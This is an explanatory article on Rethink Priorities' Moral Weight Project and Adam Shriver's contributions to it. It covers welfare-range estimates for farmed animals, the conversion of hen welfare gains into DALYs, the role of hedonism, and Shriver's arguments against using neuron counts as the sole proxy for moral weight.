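# Adam Shriver and Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, 2022–23

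## What did the Moral Weight Project try to measure?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works for donors and charities, ran the Moral Weight Project to try to compare how much welfare animals of different species can have. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023. Adam Shriver, a philosopher who works on pain and neuroscience, wrote one of its reports and co-wrote another. The project's main audience was the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use money and time where they do the most good.

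A donor in that movement could fund either a campaign to move laying hens out of cages or a health programme for people. Health programmes already have a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is the loss of a year of human life at full health through early death or illness. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell count the DALYs that a programme averts. A hen campaign averts no DALYs in the literal sense, so the donor needs a conversion factor. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer calls this factor a moral weight, the adjustment that makes the estimated impact of work for animals comparable with that of work for humans.

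The project extended five 2020 reports by Jason Schukraft at Rethink Priorities. They covered theories of welfare, ways to measure welfare across species, and whether some animals experience time faster or feel more intensely than others. The reports laid out a research programme, and Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* describes the later project as carrying out that programme.

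### From moral weight to welfare range

One way to find a moral weight is to ask people what trade they would accept. Schukraft's second report for Rethink Priorities shows that this works badly. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people in 2019, the median answer was that one human life was worth 500 chickens. A commenter repeated the survey with 263 people and got 25. Schukraft also distrusted expert intuition, because people favour large, furry, big-eyed animals for reasons that have little to do with welfare.

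The project therefore asked when people *ought* to be indifferent between helping chickens and saving a year of healthy human life. Fischer used four assumptions to make that question tractable. He stated them but did not defend them.

Under utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximise expected welfare, the donor chooses by comparing total expected welfare. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so a hen's welfare isn't discounted further because she is a chicken. Given both views, a hen's moral weight can depend only on how much welfare she can have. If hedonism is also true, only valenced experiences (those that feel good or bad to the one who has them) make a life go well or badly, so the team could look only for differences in the intensity of pleasure and pain. Valence symmetry is the view that a pain and a pleasure of equal intensity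 change welfare by equal amounts, so both can be measured on one scale.

Under these assumptions, an animal's moral weight equals its capacity for welfare, which is its welfare range times the length of its life. The welfare range is the distance from the worst state the animal could be in at any one moment to the best. The project estimated only welfare ranges, since lifespans are easy to look up and many comparisons cover a fixed period anyway.

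Fischer defined the "best" state for humans as the average welfare of the average person in full health, because that is the level a DALY refers to. This is well below the heights of human pleasure. The best state for a hen is likewise the average welfare of a healthy hen, and her worst state is the negative of that number. This assumes more than valence symmetry, which does not imply that an animal can be as badly off as it can be well off.

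The symmetry assumption is also a weak point. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the introductory post, had estimated that hens in conventional cages are 2.19 times as badly off as healthy hens are well off. Taken literally, that would put the ordinary caged hen outside her own welfare range, though Grilo thought the gap was small given the uncertainty. Fischer replied that the assumption was controversial and that the team had made it purely to simplify the project.

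### The hen example

Fischer's worked example uses invented numbers. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's. If the human range is 100 units wide, the hen's is 10, from −5 to 5, and 0 is her neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for her. Suppose also that, averaged over a year, a hen in a conventional cage is 50% of the way down from neutral to her worst state, and a hen in a cage-free aviary is 25% of the way down. Moving a hen from the cage to the aviary then raises her average welfare from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 units.

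The introductory post converts this gain into 0.0125 DALYs per hen per year. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, calculates 0.025 DALYs per year for the same hen.

| | Introductory post | January 2023 post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare range | 0 to 100 | −50 to 50 |
| Hen's welfare range | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 |
| Hen's gain from the move | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Positive part of the human range (one DALY, over a year) | 100 | 50 |
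| DALYs averted per hen per year | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

The gap comes entirely from where each post places the human neutral point. Fischer defines averting a DALY as saving an amount of welfare equal to the positive part of the human range for a year. The DALY framework has no states worse than death, so the introductory post puts all 100 units of the human range above zero, and 1.25 units are 1.25% of the positive part. The January post centres the range on zero, so only 50 units are positive, and the same 1.25 units are 2.5% of them.

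Written out, the conversion is

DALYs per hen per year = *w* × *n* × *d* ÷ *p*

where *w* is the hen's welfare range relative to a human's (0.1), *n* is the share of her range below neutral (0.5), *d* is how far the reform lifts her, as a share of that negative part (0.25), and *p* is the share of the human range above neutral (1 or 0.5). The project's published estimates supply *w*. Anyone who wants DALYs has to get the other three from somewhere else, and Fischer put assessments of how hens actually fare outside the project's scope.

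In reply to a commenter, Fischer said that dropping the assumption of symmetry around the neutral point would change the result by at most a factor of two. This is true of the hen's side, where *n* can rise only from 0.5 to 1, but the human side also affects the result. With *n* at 1 and *p* at 0.5, the example yields 0.05, four times the introductory figure. In Fischer's own asymmetric case, hens range from −9 to 1 and humans from 0 to 100. This yields 0.0225, although the January post gives 0.225, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

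### How the team estimated welfare ranges

Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's pain is, so the team relied on indirect evidence. It began by asking what valenced experiences, such as pain and pleasure, are for. Rethink Priorities drew on the three main answers in the literature, which are that these experiences help an organism recognize what is good or bad for it, compare options on a common scale when making decisions, and learn.

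The team derived a list of over 90 proxies from those functions. Proxies are measurable traits, such as parental care and anxiety-like behaviour, that serve as evidence about something no one can measure directly. The team applied the list to 11 kinds of farmed animal: pigs, chickens, two fish (salmon and carp), octopuses, three crustaceans (crabs, crayfish and shrimp) and three insects (silkworms, bees and black soldier flies).

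The third step was a literature review. For each pairing of species and trait, the reviewers searched the published research, widening the search to the animal's family or order if there were no studies of the species itself. They then chose one of five grades, from "likely no" to "likely yes", each standing for a range of probabilities. "Lean yes", for instance, means above 50% and up to 75%. If they found nothing relevant, the grade was "unknown". A consistency check found at least one case where the reviewers had held two animals to different standards. Honey bees had a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C) while pigs had a "lean no", so the team raised the pigs' grade.

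The finished table contains many unknowns and very few negatives. Fischer thinks this is partly because positive results are easier to publish, so researchers study traits they already expect to find. Many of the largest gaps concern emotional traits, which is awkward for a project that assumes hedonism.

The last step was aggregation, which Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes in detail. The team used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the results vary. Each of the 10,000 runs went roughly as follows.

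- For every trait, the program drew a probability from the band that the reviewers had chosen, and then drew whether the animal has the trait. An "unknown" counted as absent.
- It added up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team was confident about, and applied the formula of whichever model was in use.
- It divided the result by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait on the list.
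- It adjusted for flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady to an animal. This may indicate how fast the animal experiences time, and the team gave it a 28% chance of mattering.
- It multiplied the answer by the animal's probability of sentience, that is, of having valenced experiences at all.

The project put eight models through this procedure. One kind of formula cubes the sum of traits, so small differences in the count become large ones. The "undiluted experiences" model gives higher scores to animals with fewer cognitive abilities, on the idea that they cannot reason themselves out of a feeling. The project gave a ninth model, which only counts neurons, the same weight as each of the others.

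### What the January 2023 figures mean

Humans have a value of 1 on this scale. The table shows the published estimates for four of the 11 species, along with the median probability of sentience from Duffy's document. The sentience study did not cover shrimp, so Duffy used an earlier estimate for crabs.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
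| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.973 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.904 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.311 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.218 |

The interval for pigs spans a factor of about 200, and the one for shrimp runs from zero to above the human value. Much of this spread comes from disagreement between models. The lower bound for pigs, 0.005, comes from the neuron-count model, and the upper bound, 1.031, comes from the undiluted experiences model. A median across such different models is a compromise, and reporting it to three decimal places overstates its precision. Rethink Priorities called the numbers placeholders. Fischer has since gone further, describing the models behind them as "toy models" in a reply to Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*.

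The sentience-adjusted median of 0.031 for shrimp combines the chance that shrimp feel anything with the intensity of what they feel if they do, so it does not mean that a shrimp's worst pain is 3% as intense as a human's. The team's views about intensity alone are more favourable to animals and vaguer. Assuming hedonism and sentience, the team was 65% confident that the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of the human one, and 60% confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges.

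The figures also don't give exchange rates between lives. The 0.332 for chickens prompted the question of whether one person equals three chickens. The team said no, because a welfare range describes a single moment and leaves out lifespan. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives 10 years has one sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80. A commenter called Sabs then asked whether the team really meant that a person is worth about 50 chickens. Fischer accepted this only if one values a person purely by the welfare that person can generate, measures welfare by the intensity of pleasure and pain, adds the two up symmetrically, and ignores indirect effects. He argued that donors seldom weigh whole lives against each other in practice, and that the welfare range is useful for what they do want to know, which is how much suffering a reform averts.

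### How much depends on hedonism?

Most people think a good life depends on more than pleasure and pain. On an objective list theory, friendship, knowledge and meaningful work are good for a person even if they bring no enjoyment. Humans can have many of these goods and hens few, so rejecting hedonism should widen the gap between them. The January post estimated that this would cut the animal figures by about two thirds, "but not by much more than that".

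The argument for this number comes from an earlier Rethink Priorities post about an imaginary man called Tortured Tim. Tim is in extreme physical agony but still has friends, love, knowledge and skills. Fischer finds it highly implausible that these goods make Tim's life positive on balance while the torture lasts. If the full width of Tim's hedonic range is *H*, pain alone can take him to −*H*/2. If his other goods don't bring him back above zero, they are worth less than *H*/2 in total, and adding them extends his range to at most 1.5*H*.

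Fischer then raised the estimate twice. First, torture may destroy some of the goods, such as the exercise of autonomy. If it destroys half of them, the full set could be worth up to *H*, which brings the range to 2*H*. Second, if non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, mirror the goods, the range reaches 3*H*. A hen rated 0.1 under hedonism that can have none of the extra goods would then fall to about 0.03, which is the cut of two thirds. To be cautious, Fischer allowed for a factor of ten in the same post, or a cut of 90%. The January post dropped that allowance.

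The factor of three depends heavily on the guess that half the goods survive torture. If only a tenth of their value survives, the same arithmetic means the full set could be worth 5*H*. With matching bads, the range would be 11*H*, which is above even the cautious ceiling.

Commenters also challenged the starting intuition. One of them, Larks, described a version of Tim who has frostbite on a polar expedition but is among his oldest friends, engaged to his high-school sweetheart and keeping a promise to his grandfather. Larks judged that this Tim's life was going well at that moment. Fischer found the example compelling but stopped sharing Larks's intuition as he imagined the pain getting worse. He also reported that when he put the original case to committed objective list theorists, they accepted that Tim's life is worth living under torture. He suspected them of confusing a meaningful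 life with one that is good for the person living it.

Another commenter, Leonard, offered the reverse case, in which Sarah can either enter a machine that gives her perfect bliss or stay outside with a modest life and ordinary relationships. Many people think she should stay out for her own sake, which suggests that a few ordinary non-hedonic goods outweigh the best possible experiences. A reply defending the post showed that a factor of three is compatible with this. If pleasure can contribute at most 100 and the other goods at most 200, a life with 25 from pleasure and 100 from the other goods totals 125, compared with 100 in the machine.

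But that assumes Sarah already has half of all the non-hedonic value a person could have. Suppose she has a tenth of it, and only 10 units of pleasure, the figure Leonard used. Then staying out is better only if all the non-hedonic value a person could have is worth more than 900 units, which makes the human range more than ten times the hedonic range. Leonard granted that the objection may matter less in practice, because donors to animal causes are mostly trying to prevent suffering, and few people think other goods outweigh the worst suffering.

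Joel, a commenter who researches human-focused causes, argued that this point matters to donors. He values life, freedom, achievement and love in their own right. If life itself is very valuable, even when it feels neutral, and most animals are not sophisticated enough to have preferences about staying alive, then an extra year of healthy human life could be worth far more than the project's figures imply.

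Fischer replied by asking how much more. He said corporate campaigns for farmed animals would still look very good in many cost-effectiveness calculations even if non-hedonic goods made the human range 100 times larger relative to every other animal's. A rough calculation supports him, at least for hens. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, once estimated that such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the top global health charities if a year of chicken life counts the same as a year of human life. Multiplying that figure by 0.332 and dividing by 100 leaves a factor of about 33.

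That argument supports the campaigns only to the extent that one old estimate is reliable, and it does little to support the moral weight itself. Someone who shares Joel's values and accepts the factor of 100 would give a chicken a moral weight of about 0.003, far below the roughly 0.11 that a cut of two thirds would leave.

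## Which parts of the project were Shriver's?

Shriver came to the project as a specialist in pain. Welfare Footprint's short biography, *Dr. Adam Shriver*, lists a PhD from the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology programme at Washington University in St. Louis and postdoctoral posts at the universities of Oxford, Pennsylvania and British Columbia. While at Oxford, Shriver edited *Neuroethics and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) with L. Syd M Johnson and Andrew Fenton. Shriver's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes research on the difference between the sensory and affective components of pain and what that difference means for ethics and well-being.

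### The sensory and affective sides of pain

The sensory side of a pain is how strong it is, and the affective side is how unpleasant it is. The two usually rise and fall together, but expecting a pain, for example, can change how unpleasant people find it more than it changes how strong they rate it. Under hedonism, only the unpleasantness makes a life go worse, so a project that assumes hedonism needs evidence about the affective side.

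Shriver raised this in the forum discussion of Schukraft's 2020 Rethink Priorities report on whether some species feel more intensely than others. Schukraft had found no good measure of intensity that works across species, but pointed to evidence that gamma-band oscillations, a fast rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, may track pain intensity in humans and other mammals. Shriver objected that these oscillations seem to track the sensory side of pain. One of the studies Schukraft cited traced them to the primary somatosensory cortex, which comes earlier in processing than the regions connected with unpleasantness. Such a marker could predict how strong a pain is and still miss what matters morally.

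Schukraft accepted that the report was ambiguous. He had meant the felt badness of pain, but some of the studies he cited measured its sensory intensity or did not distinguish the two. He had left the distinction out because the report was already long and he assumed the two rarely diverge. He then asked whether a marker of sensory intensity could still be a rough proxy for felt badness in animals with brains like ours, since the two are correlated in humans.

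Shriver responded by comparing sensory intensity to activity in nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage to the body. Both correlate strongly with how bad a pain feels, but nobody would treat nociceptor activity as a marker of felt pain, because in many known cases the nociceptors are active and the pain doesn't match. Shriver thought sensory intensity had the same problem, though less severely, and that this could matter a good deal for farmed and laboratory animals, whose anxiety or anticipation may make a pain more unpleasant without making it much stronger.

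Researchers disagree about how far the two sides of pain can separate. Shriver said that many studies shift one side more than the other, but that the evidence that one can occur without the other is more controversial. Some researchers cite patients who are on morphine or have damage to the insula, a region deep in the cortex, and who are said to feel pain without minding it, but others reject that interpretation.

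Schukraft's suggestion still has some merit, because a project that needs only rough figures can use an imperfect marker, and Shriver had no better one ready to offer. When another commenter asked where in the brain to look for unpleasantness, Shriver named parts of the cingulate cortex, the insula and the amygdala, but warned that these regions take part in many other processes. For animals, Shriver mentioned conditioned place aversion, a test of whether an animal learns to avoid a place where it was in pain. This test comes closer to measuring the affective side of pain, but a hen's avoidance of a place does not show how her pain compares with a human's.

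Shriver and Schukraft agreed to continue the discussion on a call. Nothing in the exchange connects that call with Shriver's later work for Rethink Priorities.

### Who wrote the reports

Rethink Priorities published the project's results as a sequence of forum posts in 2022 and 2023, some of which summarized longer reports. Fischer wrote the introduction, the argument about Tortured Tim and the January 2023 estimates. Most of the work by other named authors is in the fourth, fifth and sixth posts, which dealt with ideas that could change how much one animal counts relative to another.

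Shriver alone wrote the fourth post, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, which argues against measuring an animal's moral weight only by the number of its neurons. The post summarises a longer report, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, also signed by Shriver alone. In a comment under the post, Shriver credited Fischer with one of its main framings, that the easier a measure is to take, the less accurately it captures what matters. Shriver also thanked Mark Budolfson, who had proposed neuron counts as a proxy, and the audience at a 2022 conference on animal minds in San Diego.

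The neuron-count report has a wider scope than the rest of the project, which estimated welfare ranges. Shriver asked whether neuron counts could indicate anything that matters morally, not just the welfare range.

Shriver co-wrote the fifth post, *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, with Fischer and Michael St. Jules, who was a researcher at Rethink Priorities. The three advise against acting on the idea that brains have parts with experiences that the whole person or animal cannot report. They credit earlier work by David Mathers and do not indicate who wrote which passages.

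The joint post takes part of its case *for* conscious subsystems from an argument St. Jules published in 2020. One of the post's objections depends on the fact that consciousness researchers rely on people's reports of their own experience, and Shriver's neuron-count report makes the same point briefly. Shriver may have brought that objection to the post, but could just as easily have taken it from there, since the neuron-count report refers readers to the post.

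Joe Gottlieb wrote the sixth post, on whether a single animal can contain several welfare subjects. The best candidate is the octopus, whose arms work with little control from the central brain. Gottlieb put the probability that an octopus normally contains up to nine such subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm, at 2.5%.

Shriver did not write the estimates post, although Fischer thanks Shriver there along with many others. Shriver is also not an author of the project's academic methods paper, *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, published in *Frontiers in Animal Science* in January 2023. Its eight authors include Schukraft and Fischer, and the first four share first authorship. In the paper, Gaffney, Lavery and colleagues set out a way to estimate welfare ranges from measurable traits and proposed that a panel of experts should decide how much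 each trait counts. They also warned that neuron counts are hard to interpret without knowing where the neurons are and how they connect. Shriver makes a similar point, but that is not evidence that Shriver worked on the paper.

### What the 2024 book adds

Oxford University Press published the project's results in 2024 as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In the preface, Fischer (2024) explains that he is the editor because he led the project, and that the contributors are not all joint authors because some of them deserve credit for particular contributions. The chapter credits are therefore better evidence of who did what than a single list of authors would be.

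The reference list of *Might intense agony be widespread*, a forum essay about pain in simple animals, names Shriver as the sole author of the chapter on neuron counts. That is second-hand evidence, but the chapter's contents support it. Several of its section headings match those in Shriver's report, including "When Might Neuron Counts Be Useful?" and "Alternative Frameworks". The heading for the general argument changed from proxies for moral weight to proxies for welfare ranges, which narrowed Shriver's question to fit the book.

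| Subject | Credited authors, 2020–23 | Credited authors, 2024 book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron counts | Shriver | Shriver |
| Conscious subsystems | Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules | No separate chapter |
| Several subjects in one animal | Gottlieb | No separate chapter |
| Intensity of experience across species | Schukraft | Schukraft, Barrett, Schnell, Trevarthen and Fischer |
| Welfare range estimates | Fischer | Fischer, Schukraft, Shriver and others |

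Shriver is listed as the third author of the estimates chapter, but appeared only in the acknowledgements of the earlier corresponding post. The chapter covers the choice of traits, the literature review and the calculations, and its long author list doesn't show which of these Shriver worked on. Shriver is not listed as an author of the intensity chapter, although the exchange with Schukraft was about intensity.

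### Did Shriver help to plan or manage the project?

No available document gives Shriver a role in planning or managing the project. The page for the conscious-subsystems post lists Fischer as Senior Research Manager, Shriver as an Academic Collaborator and St. Jules as an Associate Researcher.

The staffing figures suggest the same. In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2021) described the moral weight team as three researchers and seven contractors, with backgrounds that included philosophy, economics and entomology, but did not name them. The review did name the 14 people hired that year, including St. Jules and the entomologist Meghan Barrett but not Shriver. The full neuron-count report gives a Rethink Priorities email address for Shriver, so he had some formal tie to the organization, but contractors can have such addresses too.

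Rethink Priorities later listed the project among the work of its Worldview Investigation Team, whose five members include Fischer but not Shriver. (Derek Shiller, who is on the team, is a different person.) The Welfare Footprint biography credits Shriver only with "working on" the project, although a leading role would have been worth mentioning there.

Shriver may still have influenced the project's design in meetings or comments on drafts, which rarely leave a public record. But the evidence supports describing Shriver as a researcher and author on the project, not as one of its managers.

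### The reports on severity, duration and order

Shriver's author page at Rethink Priorities lists three more pieces, all about how to compare one pain with another. The first is about whether donors should prioritize severe but brief suffering or milder suffering that lasts longer.

The simplest way to compare pains is to multiply intensity by duration. Suppose one animal has a pain of intensity 8 for 10 minutes and another has one of intensity 2 for 40 minutes. Both come to 80, so this method treats them as equally bad. The report considers whether this arithmetic is good enough for setting priorities, needs amending or is fundamentally flawed. The answer can change the ranking a lot. If badness grew with the square of intensity, the short pain would score 640 and the long one 160.

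A postscript, *Does the trajectory of pain matter?*, discusses whether the order of good and bad experiences makes a difference, for example whether pain is worse at the end of a life. Multiplying intensity by duration leaves out order, so a hen who suffers for her first month gets the same score as one who suffers equally for her last month.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities brought pain researchers together for a workshop called "Dimensions of Pain". The aim was to find empirical methods for testing whether brief, severe pain or milder, longer pain does more harm to farmed animals overall. The organisers' examples were botched slaughter and lameness, respectively. The workshop's report gives the researchers' "updated conclusions", which suggests that the researchers did not regard the earlier work on severity and duration as final.

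These pieces seem to have been done alongside the Moral Weight Project. The author page identifies the neuron-count and conscious-subsystems posts as the fourth and fifth in the project's sequence, but doesn't place the pain reports in it. The workshop also took place after the project had ended, whichever published dates are used. According to the posts, the research ran from May 2021 to October 2022, while the preface to the book gives the project's length as 20 months, and Fischer's announcement of the book gives its end as February 2023. Since the estimates appeared in January, October probably marks the end of the research behind the posts and February the end of the writing.

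The pain reports do matter for how donors use the project's results, however. Fischer's hen example converts a welfare range into DALYs by averaging a hen's welfare over a year, which is the same arithmetic as multiplying intensity by duration. If severe pain matters more than its share of that average, the DALY figure for a reform will be wrong even if the welfare range is right. The calculation would then undervalue a reform that mainly prevents short periods of agony, relative to one that relieves mild discomfort all year.

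Shriver now works on wellness and nutrition policy at the Harkin Institute at Drake University in Iowa. He has also joined the board of Welfare Footprint, an organisation that estimates how much time animals spend in pain of different intensities.

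## Does an animal with more neurons matter more?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If welfare counted in proportion to neurons, a unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. The project's median estimate for chickens implies a factor of only three, so a donor who prefers neuron counts will give chicken welfare much less weight.

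Several writers had proposed using neuron counts to weigh animals' interests before Shriver examined the idea. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill offered neuron counts as a very rough heuristic. He reasoned that pain results from activity in certain neurons, so it shouldn't matter whether those neurons are in one human or spread across 400 chickens. On this basis he tentatively concluded that the interests of farmed animals are fairly small in total compared with those of humans. The book's online supplement, *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), argues instead that intelligence may indicate how much concern an animal merits and that neuron count is the best available proxy for intelligence.

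Scott Alexander used neurons to compare beef with chicken. He estimated that a cow has six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken and rounded her moral value up to 20 chickens. Beef still came out better than chicken, because one cow yields as many calories as 135 chickens. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears wanted a number that economists could use in cost-benefit analysis, much as they use consumption to estimate human well-being. The forum post for Rethink Priorities also lists the writer Brian Tomasik among the supporters, but Shriver's full report cites his suggestion that a small brain with a large share of its neurons active in pain might suffer more than a big brain with a small share active.

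Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of ten humans by two units each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 units. Multiplying each chicken's gain by 0.002564, which is 1 ÷ 390, gives

5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64

so helping the chickens is better. Shriver's report prints 12.82, apparently because the factor of two dropped out, and declares the humans' option the winner. The slip leaves the argument intact, since the example only shows how the multiplier works. But the correct total does show that weighting by neurons won't always favour people. In this example the two options tie at 3,900 chickens.

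### What the count stands for

In most of the arguments, the number of neurons stands in for how much information a brain can process. Shriver points out that processing also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. Neuron counts are easy to obtain only because they leave these factors out, and nobody can yet measure all of them for a whole brain.

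A commenter reasonably replied that if connections and speed tend to rise with the number of neurons, the count could predict processing capacity well even if it causes little of it. Shriver grants that adding neurons generally adds capacity. It is still uncertain how closely neuron count and capacity are correlated across very different kinds of animal. Birds, for example, have small neurons because extra weight makes flying harder.

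Neuron counts also roughly match people's intuitions, with humans above chimpanzees, chimpanzees above dogs and dogs above chickens. However, elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and few supporters of using neuron counts would accept that an elephant's welfare counts three times as much as a person's. Shriver doesn't give much weight to agreement with intuition, because ranking animals by cuteness would match many of the same intuitions.

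One could instead count only neurons in the cortex, or in the pallium, the corresponding part of a bird's brain. Shriver answered that prominent researchers, including the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, doubt that the cortex is what matters for pleasure and pain, and that it is unclear what to count in animals without one. The change would also make little difference for chickens. Another commenter calculated that the pallium holds 21.5% of a human's neurons and 27.6% of a wild junglefowl's, so counting only those neurons would lower the human-to-bird ratio from about 390 to about 300.

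Fischer suggested that anyone who needs a single proxy might do better with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size. This discounts many animals much less than neuron counts do. But it also gives some odd results, since capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas despite performing worse on cognitive tests.

### Do neurons track intelligence, and does intelligence matter?

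The argument with the most research behind it is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both claims. Researchers who study intelligence across species have not agreed that neuron counts predict it, and bees are surprisingly intelligent for animals with about a million neurons.

The second step is weaker, because an animal could presumably become better at solving problems without feeling anything more strongly, and under hedonism only the feeling counts. Most people wouldn't dismiss the pain of a child or a person with a cognitive impairment because of a low score on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can remember that the pain will soon be over.

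The comparison with children does not rule out using neuron counts. As Shriver's report acknowledges, people differ from each other much less than species do, so a supporter of neuron counts could treat all people alike and still rank them far above chickens. A neuroscientist in the comments raised a related objection, that babies have more neurons than adults. Shriver answered on the supporters' behalf that babies' neurons are wired differently and that the wiring presumably matters too.

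### Do more neurons produce stronger feelings?

MacAskill reasons that if neurons produce pain, more neurons might produce more of it, regardless of how intelligent the animal is. Shriver looked for evidence in studies of people, who can report how they feel.

The studies of brain volume have conflicting results. In one experiment, 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days increased the volume of grey matter in several regions. Another study found that people with a thicker primary somatosensory cortex were more sensitive to heat and cold pain. But studies of chronic pain most often find less volume in regions associated with pain.

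Brain scans don't support a simple count of neurons either. Activity in certain regions rises as a person reports more pain, but two people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 can show very different levels of activity. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program that could tell from a scan, with more than 90% accuracy, whether someone was in acute physical pain. It relied on a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less. Researchers still have no measure that works across all kinds of pain, and Shriver knows of no leading neuroscientist who thinks counting active neurons would provide one.

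This evidence removes one possible argument for using neuron counts to measure moral weight. It does not refute their use, because brain volume is a loose guide to neuron number and the differences between human brains are far too small to test the effect of a 390-fold difference.

Shriver therefore adds a more general argument about how neurons work. A neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold, and some inputs have much more influence than others. One upstream neuron might make it certain to fire, another might raise the chance by 10%, and a third might inhibit it. A brain could likewise trigger any behaviour that pain causes when thousands of neurons fire, when a handful fire rapidly, or when three regions are active and a fourth is silent. Evolution favours animals that respond suitably to different injuries, but this alone would not make pain grow with the number of neurons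 involved.

A thought experiment supports the same point. Replacing one direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always sets off the next, gives the network 62.5% more neurons without changing what it does. It seems absurd to say that its capacity for welfare has also grown by 62.5%. Shriver concedes that real brains tend to prune such redundant neurons, so in practice extra neurons usually do something.

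More neurons may make feelings more finely graded. Shriver takes two accounts of how this might work from an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. On the "compression" account, an animal with more gradations distinguishes more steps between the same worst pain and the same greatest pleasure. On the "expansion" account, the extra steps push those extremes further apart. Only expansion would widen the welfare range, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it. But he gives no evidence for compression either, so more neurons might still widen the welfare range in this way.

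A commenter on *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, a critical forum post, went further. The commenter had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness and had briefly been a paid intern on the project. They could not think of any philosopher or scientist who holds that more neurons make experiences more intense, and they thought the idea treats pain as a substance that a brain can make more or less of. When challenged, they accepted that perhaps nobody outside effective altruism had asked how to do the weighting.

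### Minimum requirements

Shriver accepts one link between neurons and welfare. To feel pain, an animal presumably has to represent its body, register how severe an injury is and connect this information to its behaviour, and each of these abilities requires some minimum number of neurons. A higher count might then indicate that an animal has more of the capacities that matter for welfare.

Shriver would test for the capacities directly. Bees can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and they appear to play. Few people would have predicted this from a bee's neuron count. Researchers have proposed several specific markers, such as trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap in time.

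This is sound advice where the tests exist. A commenter who wanted figures for government cost-benefit analysis objected that such tests are often missing, whereas an estimated neuron count is available for almost any species. Shriver's report partly accepts this point. Economists usually assign animals no value, and a neuron count would almost certainly be closer to the truth than zero. It also provides a single number, unlike a list of capacities. But many other methods are better than zero too, including the view that equal pains count equally in every species, and Shriver wants any weighting to take some account of that view.

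The report's conclusion is milder than the title of the forum post, which says that neuron counts shouldn't be used as proxies. Shriver recommends against using them as the *only* proxy and would include them as one component of a combined score. One commenter asked how he got from "imperfect" to "shouldn't be used", but the report doesn't conclude that they shouldn't be used at all.

### Could a large brain contain many minds?

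Shriver's evidence from brain scans depends on what people report. As another commenter pointed out, it can't rule out feelings that nobody is able to report. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules took up this possibility in their joint post on conscious subsystems. The basic argument has two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

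It follows that some parts of brains are conscious. The researcher Carl Shulman supports the first premise by arguing that human brains contain many parts at least as complex as an insect's whole brain. For the second, the three draw on a 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China use radios to carry out the functions of one human mind for an hour. If that system were conscious, the people in it would surely still be conscious.

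The argument can matter even to someone who finds it unlikely. Suppose there is one conscious system for every 220 million neurons, so that a human brain contains about 400 and a chicken's contains one. Give each premise a probability of 0.2. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

compared with one in the chicken's. With smaller subsystems the gap widens. If each needs only 10,000 neurons, and this assumption also gets a probability of 0.2, the expected numbers are about 68,801 for a human and 177 for a chicken. The ratio is 389, almost exactly the ratio of their neurons.

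Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules reply that even a ratio of 400 would leave campaigns for caged hens ahead of the best health charities. The lowest of the three estimates they cite makes the campaigns 5,000 times as cost-effective if human and chicken welfare count equally. Dividing by ten for caution leaves 500, only slightly above 400. The comparison also assumes that a chicken's subsystems feel as intensely as a human's. If they felt a third as intensely, the campaigns would need an advantage of about 1,200 rather than 400.

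Their objections to the first premise matter more. Scientists who study consciousness mostly look for its correlates, meaning brain activity that reliably occurs when people report an experience. These correlates don't explain why anything is conscious, so similar activity in a part of a brain that can't report anything is weak evidence that the part has experiences. Hens can't report anything either, but their behaviour provides separate evidence of feeling, and nobody has comparable evidence for a cluster of neurons.

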